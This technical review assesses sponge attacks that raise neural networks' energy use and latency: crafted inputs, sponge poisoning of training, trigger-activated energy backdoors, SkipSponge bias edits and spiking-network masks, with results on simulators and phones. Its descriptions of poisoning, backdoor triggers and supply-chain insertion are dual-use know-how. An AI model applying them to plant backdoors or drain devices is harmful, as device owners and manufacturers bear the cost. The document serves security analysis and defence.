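| DenseNet-121 | 0.755 | 0.783 | 3.6% | 11% |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.711 | 0.726 | 2.2% | 5% |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.747 | 0.763 | 2.1% | 6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.821 | 0.844 | 2.9% | 13% |

Shumailov and colleagues summarise the increase as 1–3% and call it marginal. The genetic algorithm fell short of even that range. It raised the energy by less than 0.5% on the three ResNets, and on MobileNetV2 its images used slightly less energy than ordinary photographs. Starting from random noise probably held it back, because noise produces more zeros than photographs do, and the algorithm had to make up that difference before it could exceed the photographs' energy use.

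Part of the gap between these results and the slowdown of 1.48 comes from the measure. With small changes to the input, Krithivasan and colleagues divided the sparsity by 1.25 on average, which means removing 20% of the zeros. L-BFGS removed a similar share on ResNet-18, 22% of the zeros after ReLU, but only 3.5–13% on the other networks. The benefit of skipping zeros differs more between the two simulators. In the energy simulator, skipping every zero in ResNet-18 saves only 13% of the energy, so even a perfect attack could raise energy use by no more than about 15%. The Cnvlutin simulator measures running time on a design whose main purpose is to run faster by skipping zeros.

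On language models, the same paper reports increases of up to about 30 times, mostly because the model has to process and produce more text. Strange input can also add computation without being any longer, because a translation model may split it into more tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With the dictionaries of common English word pieces that Shumailov and colleagues describe, "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, but a single typing error turns it into seven.

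The hardware results support this explanation. For one English-to-German model, sponge examples multiplied energy use by 31 in the simulator and by 28 on a real graphics processor. Dense programs on graphics processors generally do not skip scattered zeros, as Gu and colleagues point out, so a loss of sparsity could not have caused such a large increase there. Most image classifiers scale every picture to the same size and perform the same sequence of layers, so an attacker can raise their energy use only by reducing the number of zeros. The results for the translation model therefore cannot be used to estimate the effect on the vision network in a car.

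### Whether the original results can be reproduced

*The SkipSponge attack* (te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek, 2025), which proposes an attack on a model's stored parameters, casts some doubt on these experiments. Te Lintelo and colleagues say they did not compare their attack with sponge examples because the complete code was not public and they failed to reproduce the published results. Their figure of around 3% for the maximum effect on image classifiers restates what Shumailov and colleagues reported and is not an independent measurement. The original table gives slightly more, 3.6% on DenseNet-121.

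The two papers disagree about whether all the attack code was available. Shumailov and colleagues state that they released their sponge examples, the attack code and the simulator. At least the simulator must have been available, because te Lintelo and colleagues used and extended it for their experiments. They do not say which part of the attack code was missing, which results they tried to reproduce or how far their results differed.

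Müller and Quiring provide better evidence. Their own versions of the two crafting methods also produced sponge examples that raised the density (see the previous section), so it is reasonable to accept that these methods remove zeros from the activations of image classifiers. The evidence that they increase energy use is weaker, because Müller and Quiring's comparison covered only density.

Measurements on real machines would be even harder to reproduce. In black-box experiments on two servers with similar configurations, Shumailov and colleagues sometimes found that energy and time differed by a factor of up to 10. They list the weather outside as one influence on how well the attacks perform. This variation doesn't affect the simulated results for vision, because the simulator produces the same result every time, but a 3% difference probably wouldn't show up clearly on a real device.

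### Spiking networks

Attacks can have a larger effect on hardware that does almost nothing unless a neuron is active. In a spiking network, each neuron adds up incoming pulses, and the total slowly leaks away between them. When the total crosses a threshold, the neuron sends a pulse along all its outgoing connections. Each pulse on each connection is one synaptic operation. Chips built for these networks, such as Intel's Loihi, use most of their computing energy on these operations. Most neurons are silent most of the time, so an attacker has a lot of room to add pulses.

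Raptis and Stratigopoulos had white-box access to the three spiking networks they attacked. One network recognises handwritten digits and another recognises hand gestures, both from event camera recordings. Event cameras report changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures. The third network recognises spoken digits from the output of a simulated artificial ear. All the inputs are grids of zeros and ones, where a one marks an event at a particular place (or sound frequency) and time.

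Raptis and Stratigopoulos tried two kinds of attack. The first makes a separate change to each recording, pushing every neuron to fire at every time step and the neuron for the original label to fire more often. The second applies one fixed mask to all recordings, which turns zeros into ones and ones into zeros at certain positions. To choose those positions, they averaged over 100 to 200 training examples how each position in the input affects the number of pulses, and picked the ones where a flip was expected to add the most pulses.

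| Task | Synaptic operations, crafted per recording | Labels kept | Synaptic operations, one mask for all | Accuracy before and after the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | × 1.50 | 99.5% | × 1.19 | 98.2% → 90.2% |
| Spoken digits | × 1.61 | 99.9% | × 1.24 | 76.2% → 65.8% |
| Hand gestures | × 2.60 | 98.5% | × 1.09 | 86.7% → 81.1% |

Counting pulses would have been misleading here. On handwritten digits, the individually crafted recordings produced 1.87 times as many pulses but only 1.50 times as many synaptic operations, because many of the extra pulses came from neurons with few outgoing connections.

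Crafting a recording took from about 1 second to 4 minutes on a powerful graphics processor, so Raptis and Stratigopoulos treat the larger increases as an upper limit and the mask as the realistic threat. The mask takes about a minute to make and almost no time to apply, but it lowers accuracy by 5.6 to 10.4 percentage points, which a user might well notice.

They suggest that someone could deliver the mask through compromised camera software or a fixed light source in view of the camera. The software route seems plausible, but the light source is harder to believe because the mask specifies individual time steps and would have to stay aligned with the start of each recording. The mask also deletes events by flipping ones to zeros, which a light cannot do reliably. In their experiments, they applied the mask digitally.

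A universal change of this kind may be harder to find for ordinary vision networks. According to Raptis and Stratigopoulos, the researchers who attacked the YOLO object detector through non-maximum suppression had first tried to increase the computational load of the network itself with one change for all pictures, and reported that this failed.

The energy figures for spiking networks are estimates too. Raptis and Stratigopoulos multiplied the number of synaptic operations by 23.6 picojoules, the published figure for the first Loihi chip. This leaves out the energy used to update the neurons' totals and the power the chip draws when idle. On hand gestures, the estimate rose from 8.98 to 22.22 millijoules per recording with changes crafted for each recording, and to 9.79 with the mask. At one recording per second, the mask would add about 7 watt-hours over a year of continuous operation,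 roughly half the charge of a phone battery. A device that used all its energy on synaptic operations and normally ran for 100 days would run for about 92 with the mask. A real device also has to power its sensor and radio, so its running time would fall by less.

SpikeAttack (2022), an earlier attack by the group behind the Cnvlutin experiments, worked on photographs converted into pulses. Raptis and Stratigopoulos report that it caused 1.7 to 2.5 times as many pulses and left more than about 95% of labels unchanged. Spiking networks therefore seem vulnerable with both kinds of input, though all these figures count activity inside the network, not measured power use.

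### What a simulator can and cannot show

The main advantage of a simulator is that it isolates the effect of zero activations. On a real graphics processor, temperature control and coarse measuring tools easily hide a 3% difference in a computation that lasts a fraction of a second. A simulator has no temperature and counts every operation, so if two pictures differ only in the zeros they produce, any difference in the results comes from those zeros. Researchers can also use it to compare designs that they cannot buy. The experiments so far show that an input can remove zeros and that a chip working as modelled would then need more time or energy.

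The size of the increase in energy use depends on how the simulator models the chip. The ratio of the energy used when skipping zeros to that of dense execution stays the same only if the assumed energies of a multiplication and a memory access change by the same factor, although te Lintelo and colleagues argue that it is independent of such assumptions. Suppose dense execution needs 1,000 multiplications and 10 memory accesses, and skipping zeros reduces these to 600 and 9. At 3.7 picojoules per multiplication and 1,950 per memory access, the ratio is 19,770/23,200, or 0.85. If a memory access used only 195 picojoules, the ratio would be 3,975/5,650, or 0.70. An attack that removed every zero would then raise the energy use by 42% instead of 17%, for the same network and picture. A chip that needs main memory less often because it keeps more values close to its arithmetic units could therefore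 be more vulnerable than the simulated chip.

Coarser number formats may weaken the sparsity attack. Shumailov and colleagues assumed full-precision numbers, but they note that newer hardware often stores values much less precisely. This lowers the maximum density a network can reach, because rounding turns small activations into zeros. The attack works partly by creating many small positive activations, so such hardware might round some of them back to zero without any deliberate defence.

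The simulator by Shumailov and colleagues is too coarse to estimate running time, so their vision results on simulated hardware cover only energy. The Cnvlutin simulator models the chip's timing cycle by cycle, but Krithivasan and colleagues checked it against published figures for the design, not against a physical chip. Neither simulator includes the cooling, the battery or the other programs that share the device, and these determine whether a chip that does 20% more work gets hot enough to slow itself down.

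It is also unclear how many devices contain such chips. Te Lintelo and colleagues write that none of the zero-skipping accelerators discussed in earlier papers on sponge attacks has been built as a physical chip, and that their designers got the performance figures from simulators and design software. Shumailov and colleagues had written that real implementations of these techniques existed by 2021. Both claims may be true, since a commercial chip can skip zeros without following any of the published designs. But an attacker would need to know whether the particular chip in a phone or car skips zero activations, which can't be determined by simulation.

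## Attacks through training data and weights, tested on simulated chips

An attacker who relies on crafted inputs needs a constant supply of new pictures. Reusing a few would be quicker, but Cinà and colleagues point out that a service can detect the repeats by comparing each query with earlier ones.

An attacker who tampers with the network itself has to act only once, and every later inference can use more energy. The pictures can be ordinary, so checking them doesn't expose the attack. Sponge poisoning changes how the network is trained. An energy backdoor also changes the training, but it raises energy use only when a chosen pattern appears in the picture. SkipSponge edits a network that someone else has already trained.

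### Sponge poisoning

Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, or updates, that reduce its error on the training pictures. Cinà and colleagues add a reward for non-zero activations to some of these updates. The attacker looks for weights w that make the following quantity as small as possible:

Σ_D L(x, y, w) − λ · Σ_P E(x, w)

L is the network's error on a picture x with the label y, and the first sum runs over the whole training set D. E is roughly the number of non-zero activations that x produces, and the second sum runs over P, the pictures whose updates the attacker controls. Because of the minus sign, more non-zero activations lower the total. λ sets how much weight these activations get relative to accuracy.

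Despite the name, the attacker changes only the rule for updating the weights, not the training pictures or labels. Someone who can only add pictures to the training set can't carry out the attack in this form, and Cinà and colleagues leave that case to future research.

Counting non-zero activations exactly would cause the same difficulty as in the attacks through the input, because the count changes in jumps. Cinà and colleagues use a smooth estimate, to which each activation a contributes

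a² / (a² + σ)

Here σ is a small constant that the attacker chooses, unrelated to the variance in batch normalization. With σ = 0.0001, an activation of 0 contributes nothing, 0.01 contributes 0.5, 0.1 contributes 0.99 and 1 contributes 1.00. This is closer to a true count than the tanh estimate in the previous section, which gave an activation of 0.1 only 0.46. A smaller σ brings the estimate closer still, but the curve then rises steeply next to zero and is almost flat everywhere else, so small changes to the weights rarely affect the estimate and give little indication of how to adjust them. Cinà and colleagues tried values from 0.1 down to 10⁻¹⁰ and used values between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ for their main results.

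They also tried rewarding the size of the activations, as Shumailov and colleagues had done for sponge examples, but this mostly failed. With VGG16 trained on pictures of faces, energy use fell by about a quarter and accuracy fell from 77.1% to 18.9%. This reward favours large activations over many non-zero ones, and it conflicts with weight decay, a common part of training that keeps the weights small.

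### Results on three sets of pictures

Cinà and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and the much larger VGG16 on CIFAR-10, on 43 kinds of German traffic signs, and on celebrity faces sorted into eight classes by make-up, smile and open mouth. They estimated energy use with Shumailov and colleagues' simulator. The table shows the results when the attacker controlled 15% of the updates and used the larger values of λ. The last column is calculated from the published ratios.

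| Pictures and network | Accuracy, clean → poisoned | Energy ratio, clean → poisoned | Increase in energy | Share of the saving removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.3% → 90.9% | 0.749 → 0.922 | 23% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 88.0% → 87.9% | 0.689 → 0.894 | 30% | 66% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 94.7% → 92.9% | 0.767 → 0.967 | 26% | 86% |
| Traffic signs, VGG16 | 93.3% → 93.2% | 0.708 → 0.956 | 35% | 85% |
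| Faces, ResNet-18 | 76.2% → 78.1% | 0.673 → 0.978 | 46% | 93% |
| Faces, VGG16 | 77.1% → 79.7% | 0.627 → 0.984 | 57% | 96% |

The sponge examples in the previous section removed only 5–22% of the saving in the same simulator. Those tests used other photographs and mostly other networks, but the gap is too wide for these differences to explain all of it. Training sets the thresholds below which activations become zero, so an attacker who controls it can lower them, and the later layers can learn to handle the extra non-zero values. An attacker who controls only the picture has to work with the thresholds as they are.

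The activations inside the poisoned networks fit this account. The convolutions' outputs were already almost never zero, so the attack could hardly make more of them non-zero. The increase in non-zero activations came from ReLU and from max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. In some layers, every activation after ReLU became non-zero. On CIFAR-10, the share of non-zero activations in ResNet-18 rose from about 50% to 90% after the first ReLU, but by only about 10 percentage points after the last.

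Across the settings Cinà and colleagues report for this method, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points and rose by as much as 3.1. They suggest that a network with more active neurons can work with smaller weights, which may make its decisions less erratic. Their tables give one figure for each setting, so some of the gains may be due to chance. They also chose σ and λ separately for each network and image dataset to get high energy use with little change in accuracy. Accuracy might fall further if an attacker had less opportunity to tune these values.

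Poisoning a smaller share of the updates hardly weakened the attack. When the share fell from 15% to 5%, the increase for VGG16 on faces fell only from 57% to 56%. A likely reason is that the ordinary updates penalise errors but not non-zero activations, so they do little to undo the attacker's work. Poisoning 5% of the updates adds roughly 5% to the computation for training, because each picture in P needs a second pass through the network.

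### From an energy ratio to a percentage

The energy ratio compares a chip that skips zeros with one that does not, while a device's owner wants to know how much more energy the poisoned network uses than the clean one. The two networks have the same layers and therefore need the same energy under dense execution. Suppose this is 100 units per picture. For VGG16 on faces, the clean network then uses 62.7 units with zero-skipping and the poisoned network 98.4:

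98.4 / 62.7 = 1.57

The poisoned network uses 57% more energy than the clean one. Subtracting one energy ratio from the other gives 35.7 percentage points, which is the increase as a share of the dense energy, not of the device's previous energy use. Because the ratio can't exceed 1, no attack could increase energy use here by more than 1/0.627 − 1, or 59%.

These percentages assume a chip that skips every multiplication by a zero activation and saves on memory traffic as the simulator models. The ratio also leaves out the energy used by the camera, the radio and all other components.

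The ratio also does not show the absolute increase in energy. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, ResNet-18 performs about 2 billion operations and VGG16 about 20 billion, so the same percentage increase adds far more energy on VGG16. Cinà and colleagues argue that their attack also slows inference, which is plausible because the chip has more work to do, but these results cover only energy.

### A backdoor that raises energy use on demand

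If a network uses more energy on every picture, anyone who measures its energy use may notice. A backdoor, by contrast, is a behavior trained into a network that stays dormant until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The trigger usually causes a wrong answer, but in the energy backdoor by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, it reduces the number of zero activations instead.

Training has two phases. One builds in the backdoor, and the other hides it by keeping energy use low on pictures without the trigger. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues tested the method with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which contains small pictures of 200 kinds of object.

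Brachemi Meftah and colleagues conclude that an attacker can build in the backdoor without harming the network's overall accuracy. In their survey, they also write that experiments confirm existing backdoors raise energy use on pictures with the trigger.

Hiding the backdoor is harder. In their survey, Brachemi Meftah and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks may fail to keep energy use on clean pictures as low as in an untampered network. Part of the increase is then permanent, and measurements on ordinary pictures could reveal it. They cite the difficulty of Tiny ImageNet and the conflict between raising energy use on pictures with the trigger and keeping it low on clean ones, which may exceed the network's capacity. The conflict makes sense, because lowering a channel's threshold leaves fewer zeros for every picture, with or without the trigger. A trigger that covers only part of the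 picture is also limited in the early layers, where it can change only the activations close to it.

The survey by Gu and colleagues describes a different attack with a similar name, the sponge backdoor, in which a trigger prolongs non-maximum suppression in an object detector. Results from that attack don't show what an attacker can achieve by removing zeros from activations.

### SkipSponge and the biases of a finished network

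Sponge poisoning requires influence over training, but SkipSponge, by te Lintelo and colleagues, needs only the finished network and a small sample of the training data. It changes the biases, which are fixed numbers that a layer adds to its sums before ReLU. The offset β in batch normalization is one example. All positions in a channel share the same bias, so raising it increases all of the channel's values and makes some of the negative ones positive.

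The row of pixels in the first section gave these values after batch normalization:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5 | 2.5 | −1 | −3.5 | −2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1 |
| Bias raised by 1.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.1 | −2.4 | −0.9 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| After ReLU | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 0.1 |

The original values have a standard deviation of about 2.2, so a step of 1.1 is half a standard deviation, the step size te Lintelo and colleagues used in their main experiments. A single step raises the density from 50% to 75%. It also raises the activations that were already positive, which is why the attack can harm accuracy.

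SkipSponge first runs a small sample of images through the network and records the mean and standard deviation of the values in each channel. It then works through the layers from first to last, starting in each layer with the channel whose mean is lowest, since that channel probably produces the most zeros. It raises the channel's bias one step at a time, checking accuracy and estimated energy after each step, until the total change reaches two standard deviations. If accuracy falls by more than a set limit (5% in the main experiments) or energy use drops, it undoes the last step.

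Most of the extra energy came from the first few layers, which have the most activations and relatively few biases, so each bias affects many values. But changing these biases used up the permitted loss of accuracy almost at once, leaving little room for changes in later layers. The attack can work with a very small sample of pictures. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, 1% of the training set increased energy by 4.0%, and five pictures increased it by 3.3%.

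Te Lintelo and colleagues compared SkipSponge with sponge poisoning, for which they used the published code. The table gives the accuracy of image classifiers after each attack and the increase in their energy use.

| Pictures and network | Accuracy before | SkipSponge | Sponge poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, VGG16 | 99% | 94%, +11.8% | 97%, +8.9% |
| Handwritten digits, ResNet-18 | 99% | 94%, +6.7% | 98%, +6.4% |
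| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 91% | 89%, +4.0% | 86%, +32.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92% | 87%, +3.0% | 91%, +22.6% |
| Traffic signs, VGG16 | 88% | 83%, +6.5% | 74%, +25.8% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 93% | 88%, +3.6% | 92%, +13.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG16 | 55% | 50%, +3.3% | 44%, +38.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 57% | 52%, +1.4% | 54%, +24.8% |

SkipSponge raised energy use by 1.4% to 13.1% across the networks in the study. The largest increase was on an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them, trained on handwritten digits. SkipSponge did better than sponge poisoning on autoencoders and on networks that generate pictures. On the traffic-sign classifiers, which most closely resemble a car's vision system, it raised energy use by 3.6% and 6.5% and lowered accuracy by five points. When te Lintelo and colleagues allowed each attack to lower ResNet-18's accuracy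 on CIFAR-10 by one point, SkipSponge raised energy use by 2.1% and sponge poisoning raised it by 22.6%.

The comparison by Te Lintelo and colleagues is also an independent check on the sponge poisoning results of Cinà and colleagues. The increases in energy on CIFAR-10 were similar. The accuracy of VGG16 fell much further, by 14 points on traffic signs. Te Lintelo and colleagues used the same λ and σ throughout, while Cinà and colleagues tuned them for each case, which may account for much of the difference. The increase in energy therefore seems robust, but keeping the loss of accuracy to about three points probably takes careful tuning.

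Te Lintelo and colleagues also replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. The energy ratio was then close to 1 even without an attack, which supports the explanation that the attacks work by removing ReLU's zeros.

### Access, visibility and persistence

The table compares the attacks on image classifiers. The range for sponge poisoning combines the results of both groups.

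| | Sponge poisoning | Energy backdoor | SkipSponge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Control of a small share of the training updates | Control of the training | The finished network's weights and at most 1% of the training data |
| Effect on energy | +6% to +57% | An increase when the trigger is present | +1.4% to +11.8% |
| Affected pictures | All | Mainly those with the trigger | All |
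| Possible signs | High density in every layer | Some extra energy use even without the trigger | Slightly lower accuracy |

Sponge poisoning leaves the clearest traces inside the network. In VGG16 on CIFAR-10, te Lintelo and colleagues found that it raised the share of positive activations by 10–50% in every layer, to more than 99% in some. SkipSponge left some layers unchanged and raised others by only a few percentage points, and it shifted the average bias less. An owner who knows that the network used to recognise 93% of traffic signs would notice if SkipSponge cut this to 88%, but someone who downloads the network without a reliable accuracy figure would not.

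Without a clean copy of the network, an owner can't easily tell what energy use is normal. The clean networks of Cinà and colleagues had ratios between 0.627 and 0.767, depending on the network and the pictures. A limit on energy use would reduce the damage but wouldn't necessarily expose the attack, because the attacker can lower λ to stay below it. With λ = 1, the ratio of VGG16 on traffic signs rose from 0.708 to about 0.82 instead of 0.956.

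Gu and colleagues treat an attack's persistence, meaning how long it remains effective, as separate from the harm it does. Extra activations built into the weights last until someone repairs or replaces the network, and every copy of the file has them. Restarting the device does not help if it reloads the same file. Further training can repair the network, but Cinà and colleagues consider this too expensive for most users (the section on defences covers the tests). The energy backdoor persists in the same way, but its extra effect appears only while the trigger is in view, so the attacker needs access to the scene or the camera as well as to the training.

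### Access in a supply chain

Cinà et al. and te Lintelo et al. assume access to the network and do not show how an attacker would get it. In the main scenario for sponge poisoning, a customer sends the training data to an outside company and checks the accuracy of the network it gets back. A carmaker that buys a finished vision system similarly depends on its supplier. The supplier would gain little from wasting energy, so a dishonest employee or an intruder on its computers seems the more plausible attacker.

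If a manufacturer measures a poisoned network on the real chip before settling on the battery, cooling and deadlines, it will design for the higher consumption or reject the network. The harm is then mostly a more expensive device. The attack is more dangerous if it arrives in a later software update, when the hardware is already in use and the manufacturer may test only accuracy. The energy backdoor's second training phase is meant to let the network pass an energy test on ordinary pictures, but the test may still expose it if some of the extra energy use remains without the trigger.

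Te Lintelo and colleagues also describe an attacker who downloads a good public network, alters it and uploads it again for others to use. This attack seems more likely to affect a small maker of cameras or apps than a carmaker, since a small firm is more likely to install a public network unchanged. Further training on the firm's own pictures might remove part of the effect. Their other attacker is an insider who edits the weights directly. Digital signatures on updates would stop outsiders from replacing the weights, but not someone who can change them before the company signs the update.

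With federated learning, an attacker would not need to work for the manufacturer to gain access, because participants' own devices compute the updates. But Cinà and colleagues' evidence that a few updates are enough comes from ordinary training runs, without separate participants and a server. A server that rejects unusual updates might make the attack harder. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) applies the same training algorithm to networks that run on users' devices, where researchers can measure the effect on physical hardware.

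## What has been measured on physical devices

A sparsity attack can raise a device's energy use only if the network produces zero activations and runs on hardware that saves energy on them. A phone contains several processors, and an app that runs its network on the general-purpose one doesn't benefit from zero-skipping circuits elsewhere in the phone.

### Phone chips that skip zeros

Zero-skipping has been built into physical chips, although Te Lintelo and colleagues remark that none of the accelerators in earlier papers on sponge attacks exists as one. *Sparsity-aware and Re-Configurable NPU Architecture for Samsung Flagship Mobile SoC* (2021) describes a commercial neural processing unit (NPU), the part of a phone's chip built to run neural networks. It skips zeros in each layer's input, which consists mostly of the previous layer's activations. In measurements on the finished chip,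 one core processed 290.7 images per second with Inception-v3, an image classifier, and performed 13.6 trillion operations per joule.

Those figures also imply that an attack would waste little energy. Inception-v3 needs roughly 11 billion operations per image, so the core would draw about a quarter of a watt at that speed, if both figures hold at the same clock speed. An attack that raised this by 20% would add 0.05 watts, far less than a phone's screen uses.

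The NPU in an earlier Samsung chip, the Exynos 9820, runs about 3.3 times as fast, and does about 3.2 times as much work per joule, when 75% of a network's weights are zero as when none are. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, by Zijian Wang and colleagues, cites the chip to show that sparsity attacks on phones are viable. It is weaker evidence than it may seem, because these gains come from zero weights, which sparsity attacks do not target.

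The arrangement of the zeros matters as well as their number. In *Beyond Status Quo NPUs*, Venieris lists Samsung's Exynos NPU as one that can exploit randomly placed zeros. His slides also compare two networks, each with 83% zeros, one in a regular pattern and the other scattered. One network takes 2 milliseconds and the other takes 5. He treats varying sparsity as an everyday scheduling problem, since it is impossible to predict exactly how long the next request will take on an NPU shared by several programs. An attack would add to that uncertainty.

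*ROZK* reports that a fabricated research chip performs 191 billion operations per second when no activations are zero and 324 billion, counting skipped operations, when 60% are zero. An attack that removed every zero from a network with 60% zero activations would therefore make it take 324/191 = 1.70 times as long to run on this chip. The simple estimate used earlier for image classifiers, which assumes that work is proportional to density, would give a factor of 1/0.4 = 2.5.

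The two speeds fit a rule in which about 32% of the running time under dense execution is fixed and the other 68% is proportional to density:

T = 0.32 + 0.68 · d

On the simulated Cnvlutin, small changes to the input reduced sparsity by a factor of 1.25 on average. The same reduction on this chip would lower sparsity from 60% to 48%. The density d would then rise from 0.40 to 0.52, and the running time would increase by about 14%, compared with the 30% that the proportional rule predicts. Two speeds are too few to confirm that the relation is linear, but they suggest that the proportional rule overstates the slowdown on a real chip.

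Some chips save energy on zeros but not time. When an activation is zero, they switch off the multiplier's clock for that step (clock gating), but the next multiplication does not start any sooner. A sparsity attack on such a chip therefore raises energy use without increasing running time, unless the extra heat makes the chip slow down.

Neuromorphic chips such as Intel's Loihi would probably lose the most efficiency under these attacks, but the energy increases given earlier for spiking networks are estimates, not measurements on a chip.

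### Why graphics processors gain little from scattered zeros

A graphics processor is fast because it applies one instruction to many numbers at once. On Nvidia's processors, 32 threads usually run the same instruction together. Skipping the multiplication for a single zero activation saves no time, because that thread has to wait for the other 31. The group can skip the step only if all 32 activations are zero. If half of all activations are zero and they are scattered independently, this happens in about one in four billion groups (0.5³²). With 90% zeros, it happens in only 3% of groups. Zeros in real networks cluster somewhat, so the true shares are higher, but ordinary programs don't check for such groups.

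The alternative is to sort out the non-zero values before or after multiplying. *S2TA* (2021), a paper on accelerator design, describes both options. A chip can gather the pairs of non-zero numbers and divide them evenly among its multipliers, or it can multiply first and then scatter the results to their proper places in the output. Both methods need additional buffers, and *S2TA* argues that the extra area and energy use are a particular drawback in mobile and embedded devices.

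An engineer can compress a network's weights once, after training, but a program has to compress the activations again for every input. Oh, So and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exploiting Activation Sparsity for Fast CNN Inference on Mobile GPUs* that this is why research on activation sparsity has mainly targeted NPUs with special circuits for compression. Their own work uses mobile graphics processors, so exploiting activation sparsity without such circuits is harder but not impossible. Müller and Quiring also mention a convolution program by Kurtz and colleagues that exploits activation sparsity on general-purpose processors. An attack on this kind of software would need a device that runs it, but not a special chip.

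Nvidia's support for zero weights avoids most of the sorting by requiring two zeros in every group of four weights. The processor stores the other two weights with their positions and needs only half the multiplications, regardless of the input image.

### What this means for car computers

The graphics processor in Nvidia's Orin, a computer for cars and robots, belongs to the same generation as the A100 and supports the same pattern of zero weights. The higher speeds Nvidia quotes for "sparse" networks on these processors are for networks with this pattern, and do not measure the effect of zero activations.

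General performance figures don't show whether a chip skips zeros either. For example, Samsung says on its *Exynos 2600* page that the phone chip's NPU performs 113% better in generative AI than its predecessor. Zero-skipping could contribute to such a gain, but so could more multipliers, faster memory or better software.

For a car computer from Nvidia, Tesla, Mobileye or Qualcomm, a direct test would be more informative. An engineer could run the same layer on the accelerator with all, half and none of the activations set to zero, and record time and power. If neither changes, the accelerator has no saving for a sparsity attack to remove. If only the power changes, the attack could drain energy and produce heat but would not directly delay the result. The test has to include the manufacturer's own software, because a chip that can skip zeros saves nothing if the software doesn't turn that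 feature on.

Measurements on phones do not establish how these attacks would affect cars. Wang and colleagues tested phones with Qualcomm processors partly because Qualcomm also supplies chips for autonomous vehicles. But a vehicle's computer has different accelerators and cooling, and it draws on a far larger battery.

### Networks that produce few zeros

Zero-skipping also saves little if the network's activation function rarely returns zero. Many recent object detectors, including widely used versions of the YOLO family, use SiLU instead of ReLU, and most vision transformers use GELU. Both functions are smooth curves that shrink negative values without removing them:

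SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below x. Hard-swish, an approximation of SiLU that needs less computation, is exactly zero only when x is 0 or is −3 or less. MobileNetV3, one of the two networks that Wang and colleagues tested on phones, uses hard-swish in some layers and ReLU in others.

The table applies all four functions to the values after batch normalization in the first example of this report.

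| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After batch normalization | 2.5 | 2.5 | −1 | −3.5 | −2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1 |
| ReLU | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Hard-swish | 2.29 | 2.29 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 | 1.13 | 2.29 | −0.33 |
| SiLU | 2.31 | 2.31 | −0.27 | −0.10 | −0.24 | 1.23 | 2.31 | −0.27 |
| GELU | 2.48 | 2.48 | −0.16 | −0.001 | −0.05 | 1.40 | 2.48 | −0.16 |

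ReLU leaves four zeros, hard-swish leaves one, and SiLU and GELU leave none. A sparsity attack on a network that uses only SiLU or GELU therefore has almost no zeros to remove. The chip already does nearly all the calculations for every picture, much as in te Lintelo and colleagues' test with LeakyReLU.

Phones and cars often store activations as 8-bit integer multiples of a step size, which rounds values near zero to exactly zero. With a step of 0.02, the GELU value of −0.001 is stored as 0, but the SiLU value of −0.10 is stored as −5. GELU approaches zero much faster than SiLU as x becomes more negative, so a network with GELU may still have some zeros on such hardware.

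Some chips skip groups of zero bits instead of whole zero values. The number 5 is stored in eight bits as 0000 0101, so a chip that handles four bits at a time can skip the first half. Sparsity attacks tend to create small positive values, which would still save such a chip some work. But −5 is 1111 1011 in the usual two's complement notation, and neither half is all zeros, so the chip would save little work on the small negative values that SiLU and GELU produce.

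ReLU is still standard in ResNets, which many research models for driving use to process camera images. Some researchers are also putting zeros back into newer networks, mostly language models, by returning to ReLU or by setting small activations to zero. The exposure of such a network to attack depends on how it selects the activations to set to zero. If it removes every activation below a fixed size, an attacker can try to push more of them above it, but if it always keeps, say, the largest 50%, the amount of work is the same for every input and an attacker can't increase it.

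A result for ResNet-18 therefore does not apply to a vehicle perception detector that uses SiLU, even on a chip that skips zeros, so the two need separate tests.

### Poisoned networks on two Snapdragon phones

Wang and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3 on CIFAR-10, applying sponge poisoning to 25% of the training data, and ran them on two Android phones. One had a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, then Qualcomm's latest phone processor, and the other had the older Snapdragon 845. Each phone started fully charged, in flight mode, with other programs closed and the screen as dim as possible. An app ran the clean version of the network continuously on test pictures and, after a recharge, did the same with the poisoned version.

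Without an external power meter, the researchers recorded the drop in battery percentage and read the battery's voltage and current through Android's software. The percentage is an estimate. The voltage and current come from sensors in the phone, but they reflect the whole phone's power use, including the screen's.

The two methods give very different answers. The table shows the strongest poisoning setting in the published results for each network. The energy figures are the published power multiplied by the published time. (The paper labels the power in milliwatts, but its current and voltage figures imply microwatts.)

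| Phone and network | Battery used, clean → poisoned | Increase | Energy, clean → poisoned | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV3 | 16% → 21% | 31% | 15.9 → 16.3 kJ | 2.3% |
| 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV2 | 16% → 20% | 25% | 12.7 → 12.7 kJ | −0.4% |
| 845, MobileNetV3 | 16% → 18% | 13% | 6.7 → 6.7 kJ | 0.0% |
| 845, MobileNetV2 | 14% → 16% | 14% | 5.4 → 5.4 kJ | 0.2% |

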